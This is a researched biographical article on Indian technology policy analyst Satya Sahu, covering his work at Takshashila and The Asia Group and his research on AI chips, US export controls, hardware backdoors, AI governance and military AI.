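# Satya Sahu: career and research on chips, export controls and AI governance

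## Education, work at Takshashila and present position

Satya Shoova Sahu is an Indian technology policy analyst who trained in law and has written about computer chips, export controls and AI governance. He is an Associate in the New Delhi office of The Asia Group, a strategic advisory firm. Before that he was a research analyst at the Takshashila Institution, an independent centre for public policy research and teaching in Bengaluru.

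Most public information about his career comes from two employers, The Asia Group and Takshashila. The fullest account is The Asia Group's *Satya Sahu*, a staff profile that gives no dates. Takshashila has published at least three versions of a shorter profile. The two organisations agree on his degree, his former post and the newsletter he ran, but this is limited confirmation because staff usually supply the facts for such profiles. There is no particular reason to doubt a degree or a job title, though statements about how much he led or contributed need more care. He is easily confused with another AI policy analyst, the subject of Carnegie India's *Shatakratu Sahu*, who is a former senior research analyst at that think tank.

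A semiconductor is a material, usually silicon, whose ability to conduct electricity engineers can control. The word also refers to the chips made from it. Chips run televisions and cars as well as AI, which is why Nandi (2025), in *India's Semiconductor Ambitions and Global Competitiveness*, treats them as a tool of competition between states. AI chips are processors that do huge numbers of simple calculations at once, which training and running AI models requires. The best known are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia. Very few countries can produce AI chips. According to George (2026), in *Why India joining the US alliance on AI tech is an opportunity*, American firms design the most advanced ones, Taiwan manufactures 90% of them, and key manufacturing equipment comes from the Netherlands and Japan. A government that controls one of those steps can hold other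 countries back, usually through export controls, which are rules that forbid selling certain goods or technology abroad or require permission to do so. AI governance is broader and covers the laws, standards and institutions that guide how people build and use AI.

### Education

Sahu took a combined arts and law degree at the National Law School of India University in Bangalore. It was an honours degree, according to Takshashila Institution's *Satya Shoova Sahu*. He finished with an exchange semester at the Korean National Police University, which educates future police officers in South Korea. Of his two employers, only The Asia Group mentions the exchange, and it does not say what he studied there.

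He also holds Takshashila's Graduate Certificate in Public Policy, in its technology and policy stream. Takshashila Institution's *High-Tech Geopolitics Programme* describes the technology and policy course as twelve weeks long and open to technologists, lawyers, civil society and policymakers. Participants study the economics of technology platforms, political economy and ethics. If the course had the same format when he took it, the certificate is a short professional qualification, not a second degree. Neither employer gives a year for either qualification, so it is unclear whether he earned the certificate before joining Takshashila's staff or while working there.

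### Takshashila and Siliconpolitik

Sahu belonged to the Takshashila Institution's High-Tech Geopolitics Programme, which studies how technology affects relations between states. Pranay Kotasthane, the institution's deputy director, chairs the programme. Its analysts cover AI, semiconductors, strategic minerals, advanced computing and open technology (software, hardware and standards that anyone may use). The institution's co-founders include Nitin Pai, who directs it, and Narayan Ramachandran, who spent more than twenty years on Wall Street, according to its *Team Takshashila*.

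They do so from the perspective of India's national interest, according to the programme's own description. In one article from this period, Sahu asks whether new American rules on AI chips limit India to 50,000 advanced GPUs. The question is typical of the programme, whose analysts work out how changes in American rules affect India.

Siliconpolitik is Takshashila's project on the geopolitics of semiconductors. It focuses on how semiconductors are changing the global technology landscape and on India's role in it. The COVID-19 pandemic and the concentration of chip manufacturing in a few places exposed how vulnerable the supply chain was, and many governments responded with subsidies in the hope of bringing production home. Takshashila thinks India should instead use its comparative advantage in chip design to occupy strategic points in the supply chain.

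This strategy still leaves a country that designs chips dependent on whoever manufactures them, which for the most advanced AI chips means Taiwan. Sahu was one of Siliconpolitik's researchers, who were working from a policy position as well as two open questions.

Takshashila lists three team members: Kotasthane, Sahu and Sanjay Palsamudram, an engineer and venture capitalist with more than 25 years in the technology industry. Several outside contributors helped, including a senior engineer at one of the world's largest semiconductor firms. Sahu's background was in law, which is relevant to the subject because export controls are legal texts.

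### Research, newsletter and teaching

The Takshashila Institution lists technology policy, semiconductor geopolitics and AI governance as Sahu's main research subjects. After he left, it put his profile into the past tense, and that version also lists future warfare.

He also curated Technopolitik, the programme's newsletter, in which Takshashila's analysts comment on recent developments. Articles from 2024 and 2025 cover topics such as India's budget for semiconductors, American tariffs and China's guidelines for AI in education. Neither employer explains what curating involved. Presumably he mostly chose and arranged colleagues' work, though he also wrote for the newsletter.

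He taught modules on semiconductors, AI governance and "responsible strategy" in the technology and policy course he had taken himself. Takshashila does not explain what "responsible strategy" means.

Sahu also worked with two Takshashila teams outside his own programme. The Asia Group credits him with joint research with the Indo-Pacific and Advanced Military Technologies teams, on topics such as China's semiconductor capabilities and military AI. According to Takshashila Institution's *Research Areas*, the first team follows events and actors across the Indo-Pacific, and the second studies how high technology is affecting India's armed forces.

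Bylines are firmer evidence of these collaborations than the profiles are. The bylines below come from the Takshashila Institution's publication lists and the Technopolitik archive, except the one for *A Pathway to AI Governance*, which is in a separate Takshashila list.

| Work | Sahu's co-authors | Form |
|---|---|---|
| *The Techno-Economic Impact of the Israel-Hamas War* | Aditya Ramanathan, Pranay Kotasthane, Sarthak Pradhan | Working paper |
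| *A Pathway to AI Governance* | Bharath Reddy, Nitin Pai, Rijesh Panicker, Sridhar Krishna | Discussion document |
| *Artificial Intelligence: Impact and Governance* | Shrikrishna Upadhyaya, Bharath Reddy, Sridhar Krishna, Bharat Sharma, Saurabh Todi | Paper |
| *The Geopolitics of Indian Talent* | Vanshika Saraf, Adya Madhavan, Rijesh Panicker, Arindam Goswami | Paper |
| *Tensions Between Social Media and Democracy* | Bharat Sharma, Sachin Kalbag | Paper |
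| *A Survey of Chip-Based Hardware Backdoors* | None | Paper |
| *Understanding US' New Framework for AI Diffusion* | Ashwin Prasad Rao | Newsletter article, 16 January 2025 |
| *Do the AI Diffusion Rules mean India cannot get …* (on a possible limit of 50,000 GPUs) | Ashwin Prasad Rao | Newsletter article, 31 January 2025; also on Takshashila's blog |

Ashwin Prasad Rao, who also publishes as Ashwin Prasad, is a staff research analyst at Takshashila. Sahu also wrote a paper with Miheer Karandikar, which Takshashila features among Siliconpolitik's recent analysis, and another with Adya Madhavan, a research analyst in Sahu's programme. He has also co-written with Amit Kumar, an analyst in the institution's Geostrategy Programme.

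Takshashila itself published everything in the table. Most of it is joint work, sometimes by five or six people, and the bylines do not show who wrote which part. The views in *A Pathway to AI Governance* are therefore ones Sahu put his name to with four colleagues, including the institution's director. The only work he wrote alone is the survey of hardware backdoors (hidden ways into a system, built into the chip).

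### The Maitri grant project

The Asia Group reports that Sahu "led India-side research" for an inaugural Australia-India Maitri grant project on ways the two countries could work together on semiconductor supply chains. The firm does not name the grant holder, the partners or his employer for the work, and it mentions no publication. It says he did this work "most recently", right after it describes his time at Takshashila.

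The Centre for Australia-India Relations, which the Australian government established in 2023, runs the Maitri ("friendship" in Sanskrit) scheme. Australia's foreign minister, Penny Wong, announced five research grants, in fields including critical technology, in a media release of 4 August 2024, *Maitri grants and partnerships to promote Australia-India ties*. This was the first research round, according to The Australia Today's *Maitri Grants and Partnerships to promote Australia-India ties*, and each grant could be worth up to 300,000 Australian dollars.

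The holders of all five are public, which allows a guess at the right one. Indian Link's *$2.6M in Maitri Research and Cultural Partnerships Grants* has the list:

- Federation University received $283,280 for a blockchain tool that traces grain.
- Murdoch University received $270,000 to connect Australian energy researchers and start-ups with Indian manufacturing hubs.
- Deakin University received $260,613 to pilot cyber-resilience technology for farms.
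- The University of New South Wales (UNSW) received $217,904 to explore new commercial models for Australia-India cooperation in critical technology.
- Swinburne University of Technology received $164,220 for work on an additive manufacturing (3D printing) technology.

Only the UNSW project could easily have been about semiconductor supply chains. A later Indian Link article, *$5 million Maitri Grants Program recipients announced*, slightly supports this guess. It lists energy transition, semiconductors and blockchain as subjects of Maitri research grants. Murdoch's project covers energy transition and Federation's covers blockchain, so UNSW's is the most likely candidate for semiconductors.

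This is still an inference, because none of the announcements mentions Sahu or Takshashila. It also depends on the word "inaugural", which The Asia Group may have used loosely, and the Centre funds policy research between Australian and Indian think tanks through a separate fellowship scheme.

George, a research manager at UNSW, describes one version of the problem such a project would study, without mentioning the grant or Sahu. Australia has rare earths, gallium, germanium and other raw materials for chips but exports most of them to China for processing. India has a large speciality chemicals industry, including plants that process rare earths, but cannot refine raw inputs to the purity that chipmakers require. George proposes that the two countries build a refining pipeline together, with purification standards from partners such as the United States and Japan, and warns that chipmakers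 can take years to approve a new supplier's materials.

Takshashila's researchers have taken up the same subject. The institution's website features *A practical agenda for India-Australia semiconductor collaboration*, an article from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's The Strategist. It starts from the two countries' membership of the Quad, a grouping with the United States and Japan that has its own semiconductor supply chain initiative. Takshashila's notice lists no author or grant, so there are no grounds for attributing the article to Sahu or the Maitri project.

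### Departure from Takshashila and work at The Asia Group

Takshashila's website is inconsistent about whether Sahu still works there. Two versions of his profile and the Siliconpolitik team list describe him in the present tense as a research analyst. A third version of the profile uses the past tense, "was a research analyst". He is not on the High-Tech Geopolitics Programme's team list or Takshashila's general staff list.

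Sahu no longer works at Takshashila. The Asia Group lists him as an Associate and describes the Takshashila post as a previous one. The entries that still describe him there in the present tense are probably out of date. For instance, the latest dated news item on the Siliconpolitik page is a radio appearance by Kotasthane on 28 July 2023.

Neither employer says when he joined or left. He was evidently working at the Takshashila Institution by 2 August 2024, when an entry on its website named him as the person who posted a geo-economics paper by three colleagues, and he may have joined well before. The two Technopolitik articles show that he was still writing with a Takshashila colleague in January 2025. The page with the programme's team list, which omits him, also links to a post on India's entry into Pax Silica, a US-led alliance on AI supply chains. India joined in February 2026, so that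 version of the page dates from then or later. Sahu therefore most likely left between February 2025 and some time in 2026.

Sahu now works for The Asia Group, whose clients are companies. The firm set up its New Delhi office as part of an expansion in Indo-Pacific markets, Fiinews' *Markets* reported in February 2022. Ashok Malik, a partner, chairs the Indian subsidiary. The Asia Group's *India & South Asia* lists a specialist on the South Asia staff whose research and analysis help multinational companies succeed in the region.

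Sahu supports that South Asia practice, and the firm describes his expertise as research and policy analysis where geopolitics, AI and the governance of emerging technology meet. His profile includes little about his daily work and names no clients or projects at the firm. The Asia Group's *Agastya Bhatia*, a profile of another Associate in the same practice, describes supporting clients with research, analysis of regulation, market entry and due diligence (checks on a business before a client commits to it). Sahu's duties are probably similar, but with more work on technology.

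## Research on chips and US export controls

Sahu's known writing on chips dates from 2023 to January 2025, and most of it concerns what India should do about a supply chain that other countries control. The earliest piece is probably the Siliconpolitik paper with Miheer Karandikar. The Takshashila Institution lists one title by the pair, *Analysing India's Position on the Information Technology Agreement*, dated 7 June 2023. Members of that World Trade Organization agreement drop tariffs on many technology products, so the paper is more about trade policy than export controls. Sahu wrote most directly about export controls in two January 2025 articles with Ashwin Prasad Rao.

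### The AI Diffusion Framework

The AI Diffusion Framework was a US rule that would have limited how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy. Joe Biden's administration released it on 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office. The rule aimed to set the export and security terms for the global AI market, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025). *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the underlying difficulty: American firms have to expand abroad, but every new data centre is another place from which someone could divert chips.

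*What the Repeal of the US AI Diffusion Framework Means for India*, a Takshashila Institution paper by Sahu's colleagues, describes the framework's three tiers of countries. The United States and 18 allies, including Britain and Japan, could buy chips freely. Countries under an American arms embargo, such as China and Russia, could not buy them. India was in the middle tier and faced limits.

The first of the two articles, published on 16 January, was a guide to the new rules and their consequences for India. In the second, *Do the AI Diffusion Rules mean India cannot get …*, Sahu and Rao (2025) argued that the rules did not limit India to 50,000 GPUs, because that cap applied to only one of four ways to buy them. The table gives the limits as they reported them, in H100-equivalents, which express any AI chip's computing power as a number of Nvidia H100 chips.

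| Route | Who shared the limit | Limit in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| National Validated End User (NVEU) | Each approved company | 100,000 by 2025, 270,000 by 2026 and 320,000 by 2027, cumulatively |
| One-time licences | India as a whole | 50,000 through 2027, or 100,000 with a US-India agreement |
| Exemption for small orders | Each company | 1,700 a year |
| General Validated End User | Not specified | Not specified |

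An NVEU is a company approved to import AI chips, up to a cap, for its data centres. Sahu and Rao considered NVEU status the main route for India. One company at the 2027 cap could have built a cluster about three times the size of xAI's Colossus, which had 100,000 H100s and was, by their account, the largest public AI cluster in the world.

Getting approval would have been the hardest step. An applicant had to meet FedRAMP High, a US government security standard for cloud services, secure its sites to US military standards and remove China from its supply chain. The authors also thought it implausible that the US would approve any company without assurances from the Indian government.

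One-time licences were separate from the NVEU caps and went to whoever applied first, which suited urgent projects. The allowance did not renew each year, and the rule set none for the years after 2027, so companies could not plan far ahead. The exemption for small orders covered work such as drug discovery but was too small for training advanced models. The framework did not explain how the general authorisation, which dated from 2007, fitted with the NVEU caps, and the authors did not settle how useful it was to India.

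### From H100s to B200s

The caps limited computing power, regardless of the number of chips. The rule measured this power as Total Processing Performance (TPP), the official name and the one used in *Computational Resource Control*, a brief from MP-IDSA, a defence think tank in New Delhi. The measure is also called Total Processing Power. TPP is the number of operations a chip performs each second multiplied by the bit length of those operations, so two chips with the same bit length differ in TPP only if their speeds differ.

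Sahu and Rao used Nvidia's newer B200 as an example. They put its TPP at about 2.2 times that of the H100 and estimated that a cap of 100,000 H100s would allow 43,500 B200s. These figures are slightly inconsistent, because a ratio of 2.2 would allow about 45,500 B200s. The estimate of 43,500 implies a ratio of about 2.3.

The speeds of the two chips explain most of the gap. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the B200, perform 2,250 trillion operations a second (teraFLOPS), according to the Takshashila Institution article on the repeal. Sahu and Rao's figures imply 990 teraFLOPS for the H100. The B200 is therefore about 2.27 times as fast, and the cap would have allowed about 44,000 of them. Their estimate was only about 1% too low.

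Since 44,000 B200s have the same TPP as 100,000 H100s, a buyer who chose the newer chip would have given up no computing power under the cap. This casts doubt on their warning that buying B200s would use up India's allocation faster and force a choice between the quality and quantity of chips.

A comparison with Meta contains larger mistakes. Sahu and Rao wrote that the cluster that trained Meta's Llama 3 model used 350,000 H100s, with a combined speed of 346.5 billion teraFLOPS. At 990 teraFLOPS per chip, the total would be 346.5 million. The number of chips is also wrong, and conflicts with their own statement that Colossus, with 100,000, was the largest public cluster. Meta had announced 350,000 H100s as its target for the whole company by the end of 2024, and said the two clusters it built for work such as Llama 3 had about 24,000 GPUs each. The wrong chip count weakened Sahu and Rao's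 case, because it made the 2027 cap look slightly smaller than one Llama 3 cluster when it was about thirteen times as large.

### Advice to India, and the risk of dependence

Sahu and Rao advised the Indian government to seek NVEU approvals for strategic AI projects first. They also recommended that it negotiate assurances with the United States through the Quad and iCET, a US-India initiative on critical technologies, and help Indian companies pay to meet American security standards. For the long term, they advised India to prepare to use more open AI hardware, such as chips based on RISC-V, an open standard for the basic instructions a processor can execute.

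They also warned that companies building data centres as NVEUs would tie themselves to American technology, making a later move to an alternative such as Huawei's costly and impractical. Smaller operators might struggle with FedRAMP High, and cutting out Chinese suppliers could complicate partnerships in other Indian industries.

Their first recommendation would therefore have deepened the dependence they were worried about. They seem to have accepted this in order to get chips soon, with open hardware as a distant way to end the dependence. Open hardware is a weak way to escape export controls in particular because, as they pointed out, the framework could cover any type of AI chip that was powerful enough. A fast RISC-V chip made in a Taiwanese factory might have counted towards the same limits.

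Whether 50,000 would have been too few depends on how readily Washington granted NVEU status. The authors described India's needs as modest because the IndiaAI Mission, a government programme that funds computing capacity and AI models, was aiming for 10,000 to 18,000 GPUs. On the day their article appeared, CIOTechOutlook's *India Advances AI Mission with Indigenous Models and Enhanced GPU Power* (2025) reported that the government had secured 18,693 GPUs, including 12,896 H100s. By 30 May the national total had passed 34,000, according to the Ministry of Electronics & IT's *India's Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025).

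That is about two-thirds of 50,000, although some of those GPUs were weaker than an H100 and any that arrived before 2025 would not have counted. Without NVEU approvals, India could plausibly have reached the limit well before the end of 2027, though the limit would hardly have mattered with even one or two. Sahu and Rao were right about what the rule permitted, but their reassurance depended on approvals that they expected to require a diplomatic agreement.

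### The repeal and what followed

On 13 May 2025, two days before the rule was due to take effect, the US Department of Commerce announced that it was rescinding the framework, as MP-IDSA's *From Diffusion to Discretion* recounts. It therefore never became clear how freely Washington would have approved Indian companies. The calculation of caps and the advice on NVEU status were no longer of practical use, but the warning about dependence on American suppliers still applied.

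Takshashila analysts Bharath Reddy, Rijesh Panicker, Pranay Kotasthane and Rao (writing as Ashwin Prasad) then assessed the rule. They agreed with the January article that the caps were far above Indian demand and that India could have bought all the chips it wanted for the next few years. But they welcomed the repeal because multinational companies' technology centres in India might have had to seek permission for chips, or go without once the country reached its limit, and investment and skilled people would have moved to first-tier countries. They also suggested that the Indian government reconsider buying GPUs itself, since companies could now buy what they needed.

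Kotasthane objected to the design of the rule, which used one instrument to pursue national security, exports, foreign policy and American leadership in AI at once. A 2025 Carnegie Endowment article argued instead for revising the rule to keep some form of country tiers but treat India and other major partners better.

The United States continued to control chips after the repeal. The Takshashila Institution analysts describe new guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls. In it, the bureau warned companies in any country against using certain Huawei AI chips, restricted the supply of American chips to data centres suspected of training models for Chinese companies, and listed signs that a buyer might be diverting chips. American lawmakers had also proposed a Chip Security Act, which would require location tracking in advanced chips. The analysts opposed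 it as costly and a threat to the autonomy of friendly countries.

India has since joined Pax Silica, but chips are still in short supply, even where the law allows their sale. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, reports that demand still exceeds supply. India's GPU stock has probably grown since it was counted in May 2025.

### Hardware backdoors

Dependence on foreign chips also raises the question of whether buyers can trust them. *A Survey of Chip-Based Hardware Backdoors* (Sahu, 2024) examines what kinds of backdoor exist, where in the supply chain someone could insert one, and how often this has happened. It draws on published research and reported cases; Sahu did not test any chips.

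For the kinds, he borrowed an existing scheme that sorts backdoors by how they change a chip, what activates them and what they then do, such as leaking data or disabling a system. He thought policymakers would get more use from sorting them by point of entry:

- **Design** is particularly exposed, because chip designers buy ready-made circuit blocks from other firms and rely on software from three companies with about 70% of the market.
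- **Fabrication** is harder to tamper with, since an attacker needs access to the factory and detailed knowledge of the chip, but the result is also hard to detect.
- **Assembly, testing and packaging** involves many suppliers that the final customer cannot see.

Sahu found only two publicly reported cases. Cambridge University researchers discovered a backdoor in the ProASIC3, a chip with military and industrial uses, but it is unclear who put it there or whether the manufacturer intended it. In 2018 Bloomberg reported that Chinese spies had planted tiny chips on server boards made by Supermicro. The companies involved denied the report, and later investigations did not support it.

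He gave several possible reasons why there are so few cases. Good backdoors are very hard to find, the risk of exposure may deter attackers, a deliberate weakness can look like a mistake, and chip firms dislike disclosing such problems. He also said that existing security checks might be working. The evidence doesn't show which of these explanations are correct, so the survey establishes that backdoors are feasible but not how common they are.

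Sahu distinguished backdoors from accidental flaws by intent, so he counted some features that manufacturers include openly, such as Intel's Management Engine, a subsystem with deep access to the computer that has been present in virtually all Intel chipsets since 2008. Backdoors are common by this definition, although confirmed sabotage is rare. His recommendations were general: standards for secure design and manufacturing, partnerships with trusted suppliers, more information sharing, and further research.

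### China's older-generation chips

Sahu returned to the security of chips in infrastructure and defence equipment five months later in Takshashila Institution's *USA's Options to Counter China's Increasing Dominance in Legacy Chips* (2024), written with Amit Kumar. The paper covers how the United States could reduce its reliance on China for older chips, made with processes of 28 nanometres and above. Cars, power grids and medical equipment depend on these chips. China had about 30% of world manufacturing capacity for them, against Taiwan's 49%, and its share was projected to reach 39% by 2027.

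The authors adapted a framework by Kotasthane to compare the United States' options. They judged export controls a poor choice because China can already make these chips largely without foreign help. Tariffs would raise costs for Western carmakers and electronics firms. American factories could not compete on price because their manufacturing costs are 30-45% higher than those elsewhere.

They recommended moving production to friendly countries, above all India. India offers subsidies of up to half a project's cost, has low wages and many chip designers, and is less exposed to Chinese pressure than Southeast Asia. Washington could help with tax credits for companies that buy Indian-made chips, loans for investors and duty-free entry.

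The authors argued more convincingly against the first three options than for India. They explained China's advantage by noting that profits in older chips come from huge volumes at thin margins, with established suppliers nearby. India had none of that scale, and its first commercial fabrication plant had only recently received approval. As evidence that India can move quickly, they cited the growth of iPhone exports and a plant that assembles and tests chips, neither of which involves fabrication. The American difficulty was real, and a year later The Wire China's *Legacy Chips Are a Lasting Problem* (2025) reported that the United States was still finding China's growing dominance hard to curb.

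### Open hardware

This section describes the arguments of six pieces on chips that Sahu wrote or co-wrote from December 2023 to January 2025. Four of them recommend open hardware or open standards in some form. Sahu is the only author common to all four, but the preference is not unique to him. Kotasthane co-wrote one of them, and the colleagues who assessed the repeal without Sahu also called for international agreement based on open standards.

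The earliest paper is *A Potential Strategy to Navigate a Fractured RISC-V Ecosystem*, which Sahu wrote with Rijesh Panicker for the Takshashila Institution in December 2023. They asked what India should do if the United States restricted RISC-V to slow China down. Anyone may design a RISC-V processor without paying a licence fee, and the Indian government has a programme to develop them.

The body that manages the RISC-V standard moved to Switzerland to signal its neutrality, but it relies on contributions from members such as Google and Nvidia, which the US government can regulate. The authors feared that the standard would split into incompatible American and Chinese versions. They advised India to fund its own RISC-V research, find partners in Europe, Japan and South Korea, argue for openness within the standards body, and prepare to comply with US rules. They preferred that any US controls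 apply to chip manufacturing or particular patents.

CSIS's *Sustaining Standards Leadership* argues against American withdrawal from RISC-V and reports that 12 of the standards body's 24 premier members are based in China and 9 in the United States. If American companies left, Chinese companies would have far more influence over the standard, which is close to the outcome Sahu and Panicker feared.

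In *The Imperative of Open-sourcing Chip Manufacturing Processes*, a Takshashila Institution article from around May 2024, Sahu and Kotasthane asked why India has many chip designers but few chip products of its own. They partly blamed restricted access to process design kits, the files designers use to make a chip fit a factory's manufacturing rules. Factories usually guard these kits with secrecy agreements and high fees, which shut out start-ups and students. Closed kits are also a security problem because buyers cannot check them for backdoors.

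The authors compared two foreign models. Australia's National Fabrication Facility gives researchers and companies paid access to its equipment but keeps its kits closed. Canada's CMC Microsystems provides design tools and open kits, and subsidises manufacturing at partner factories. The authors proposed an Indian network in which research institutes would offer open kits and equipment, and the state-owned Semiconductor Research Laboratory would make the chips. The network would mainly help with training and prototypes. The American open kit they cited is for a 130-nanometre process, which is far too old for advanced AI chips.

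*A Primer on AI Chips* (Prasad and Sahu, 2024) is an overview of AI hardware and software for policymakers. About half of the IndiaAI Mission's budget of more than ₹10,000 crore (100 billion rupees) was set aside for GPUs, and Prasad and Sahu wanted officials to understand what they were buying. Their main concern was CUDA, Nvidia's free software for programming its GPUs, which works only with Nvidia's chips. Developers learn CUDA because most companies have those chips, and companies buy the chips because developers know CUDA. Prasad and Sahu recommended support for alternative hardware and software, and pointed to AMD's open-source ROCm, which includes a tool for converting CUDA programs.

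Some of the primer's numbers need checking. It gives the training time for OpenAI's GPT-3 as 355 years on one GPU and about 34 days on 10,000, but dividing 355 years by 10,000 gives 13 days. The primer's web page, dated 13 November 2024, names Prasad and Sahu and describes Sahu as someone who "was" a research analyst. He may therefore have left Takshashila before the January 2025 articles came out, unless someone edited the page later.

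The primer also contains the best evidence against relying on openness alone. InfiniBand, which connects the machines in a data centre, is an open standard that any company may use, but Nvidia still has most of the market because of its dominance in GPUs and its partnerships with server makers and data centre operators. Prasad and Sahu proposed paying large Indian data centre companies to adopt and help develop a newer open standard, Ultra Ethernet, in the hope that more suppliers would enter the market.

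## Research on AI governance and military AI

Sahu's work on chips often deals with the power of a few large suppliers, and so does the main AI governance paper he co-wrote. In *A Pathway to AI Governance*, Reddy, Pai and colleagues (2023) argued that AI could improve health, education and government in low-income countries, but that this might not happen if a handful of companies dominated the market. Sahu and his four co-authors published the paper in November 2023 and revised it in June 2024.

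The group thought that AI governance efforts worldwide focused on ethics and safety and neglected how to govern a fast-changing industry. They approached that question from India's national interest and started from five values: human flourishing, democracy, a stable global order, competition and environmental sustainability. They took a stable global order to mean largely that India should keep its access to the building blocks of AI and that no adversary should gain too great a military advantage.

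### Competition in the AI industry

The authors divided AI production into four stages: data, computation, models and applications. A company active in all four, as Google is, can favour its own products over those of customers who depend on it. Most Indian AI companies are exposed to this risk because they build applications, often on models and cloud services (rented computing) from Google or Microsoft.

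The group wanted companies to get people's explicit permission before acquiring, using or selling data those people generate. They pointed to the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA), an Indian system that already lets people share their financial records between institutions. They conceded that DEPA is unsuited to training AI models and helps only when someone uses a finished one. This is a large gap because much of the advantage they attributed to big companies, such as a search engine's index of the web, is in training.

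On computation, they worried about restrictive contracts and the fees cloud providers charge for moving data out. Their 2024 revision discusses Open Cloud Compute, an Indian project to join small data centres into one marketplace. They thought it could weaken the large providers but warned that its operator might distort the market, as they believed the operator of UPI, India's instant payment system, had done.

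For India's own projects, the group favoured small models, which need only modest computing power, for particular problems in fields such as farming and health. They admitted that nobody had a reliable figure for India's computing capacity or future demand. They also noted that a few large companies would probably build all general-purpose models if those models kept improving with size. General-purpose models have improved a great deal since, so small models may do less to reduce India's dependence than the group hoped.

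### Regulation and public spending

The group proposed little binding regulation. An industry-led body would write and enforce codes of conduct for cloud providers, as India's telecoms regulator had recommended. They wanted a risk-based approach to applications, with more caution where the stakes are high, similar to the risk management framework from NIST, the US standards agency. They did not list which uses would count as high-risk or name a regulator to supervise them. They proposed no licences for models and warned that early leaders in AI might capture any regulator.

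That warning applies to their own cloud proposal, since the largest providers could easily dominate an industry-led body. BehanBox's *We Need to Remove the Halo Around AI* (2026) similarly criticises the Indian government's AI summit, where technology companies and experts had a dominant part in setting the agenda. The article is about official policy and does not mention the group's paper.

They asked more of the government as a funder and a source of data:

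- A new body of data scientists and security experts would standardise government datasets and audit the agencies that hold them. It would handle only anonymised or non-personal data.
- The state would build computing resources for military and government use that also serve industry and universities.
- Open-source AI projects, including foreign ones, would receive regular grants.
- India would spend more on research and set up centres of excellence to attract AI researchers and train new ones.

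The last request was a response to India's shortage of researchers. India spends 0.64% of its GDP on research and development, against 2.4% in China, and the group cited a study that found more than 80% of India's top AI researchers move abroad. *The Geopolitics of Indian Talent* (Sahu, Saraf and colleagues, 2024), a collection of four conference papers, also covers this problem and includes proposals for engaging highly skilled Indians abroad and for centres of excellence in AI and quantum computing. The order of the names suggests that Sahu and Vanshika Saraf wrote one of the four papers together.

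The group also invited criticism on an Indian open-source software forum. In Takshashila Institution's *RFC* (request for comments), one participant asked whether India had lost these battles long ago, since the discussion was in English on a computer that Americans invented. A reply on the group's behalf rejected this and distinguished acting in the national interest from nationalism, but did not explain how India would catch up. The paper gives a better answer, that India can use its many chip designers and the bargaining power of its large market without matching the leaders at every stage.

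Sahu and Shrikrishna Upadhyaya also compared India's AI rules with those of the United States, Britain, the European Union and China, in one of four papers from a Takshashila conference on 14 February 2024. Sahu, Upadhyaya and colleagues (2024) published the four papers on 11 March as *Artificial Intelligence*. According to the collection's summary, Sahu and Upadhyaya described India's framework as a mixture of policies and guidelines, and attributed the differences between countries to their priorities and how far their legislation had advanced. In a separate paper, Bharat Sharma and Saurabh Todi recommended starting with flexible, advisory rules and making them binding as the technology matures. Their recommendation resembles the light-touch approach of the *Pathway* group, but it is not evidence of Sahu's own view.

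### Military AI

In December 2024, Madhavan and Sahu published *A Survey of Military AI Technologies*, a mostly descriptive account of what AI does for armed forces and where they already use it.

The authors classify systems by role. Analytical systems find patterns in data such as satellite images. Predictive systems forecast events such as an equipment failure or an ambush. Operational systems carry out tasks such as flying a drone. Systems in each role can help commanders plan a campaign or help a single unit in the field.

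They also classify systems by how much control people keep:

- With a human in the loop, the system recommends and a person decides.
- With a human on the loop, the system acts while a person supervises and can intervene.
- With a human out of the loop, the system acts alone on criteria that people set beforehand.

Military systems also differ in how their software works. Older systems, such as missile guidance and autopilots, follow rules that experts wrote. Machine learning systems derive their own rules from data, so they can handle more varied conditions but are harder to predict and explain. The authors regard explainable AI as a core military concern because commanders need to know when they can trust a system.

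The survey covers at least nine countries, with the most examples from the United States.

| Use | Examples in the survey |
|---|---|
| Vehicles | Ukrainian drones that map terrain and detect mines; an American F-16 under AI control |
| Target identification and autonomous weapons | Israel's Lavender, which identifies suspected Hamas members; Turkey's Kargu 2 drone; a reported 140 Indian systems on the borders with China and Pakistan |
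| Decision support | A Chinese "AI commander" for war games |
| Battlefield healthcare | An American app that estimates the risk of life-threatening bleeding |
| Logistics and maintenance | Maintenance forecasts for the F-35 fighter; British and American trials of uncrewed supply convoys |
| Data analysis | Ukrainian analysis of satellite data to locate Russian targets; a planned British, American and Australian test on sonar data |

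Armed forces disclose little about their newest systems, so Madhavan and Sahu filled some gaps with civilian products. They discuss Amazon's supply chain, Tesla's driver assistance and a Turkish system for fighting forest fires. Armies might adapt such technology, but these examples do not show what armies use. They also call the use of Kargu 2 drones in Libya in 2020 the first known deployment of a lethal autonomous weapon in battle. This is disputed because it is unclear whether the drones chose targets without human control.

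They expect several obstacles to slow adoption. Training data for war is scarce and often secret, and AI systems perform badly in conditions their training did not cover. Front-line bases may lack the electricity and computing power to run them. Old tanks and aircraft have no sensors to supply data, allies use incompatible software, and the chips come from supply chains that a rival could disrupt or tamper with.

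The authors say that their three levels of human control help preserve the chain of command and accountability, but they leave the legal and moral questions to later research. They do not recommend a minimum level of control or a ban on any weapon. Their account of Lavender suggests that the levels are not enough on their own. People approved the strikes, which would put a human in the loop, but reportedly did so with little scrutiny.

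Their advice to India is also brief. They expect China's rapid adoption of military AI to push the Indian armed forces into using it. They think India urgently needs to start by learning more about what military AI can and cannot do, so that it can judge China's capabilities and use its own systems better. It should then find trusted partners to help it develop and buy systems within a reasonable time. They do not name the partners or say which systems India needs most.

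### Catastrophic risk and loss of human control

Sahu's joint papers on AI deal mainly with present harms, markets and access. Reddy and colleagues named harms including biased decisions in hiring, lending and policing, state surveillance, disinformation, job losses, and data centres' use of energy and water. They dismissed the possibility that AI could threaten humanity's survival.

In a sidebar on "AI Hype and Doomerism", they accused Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman, among others, of "hyping speculative existential threats" in their calls for regulation. They also criticised an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, which asked for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. They agreed with the argument in *AI Snake Oil*, a sceptical book project, that the letter exaggerated hypothetical dangers and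 that the real problems were reliance on inaccurate tools, the concentration of power in a few companies and near-term security risks.

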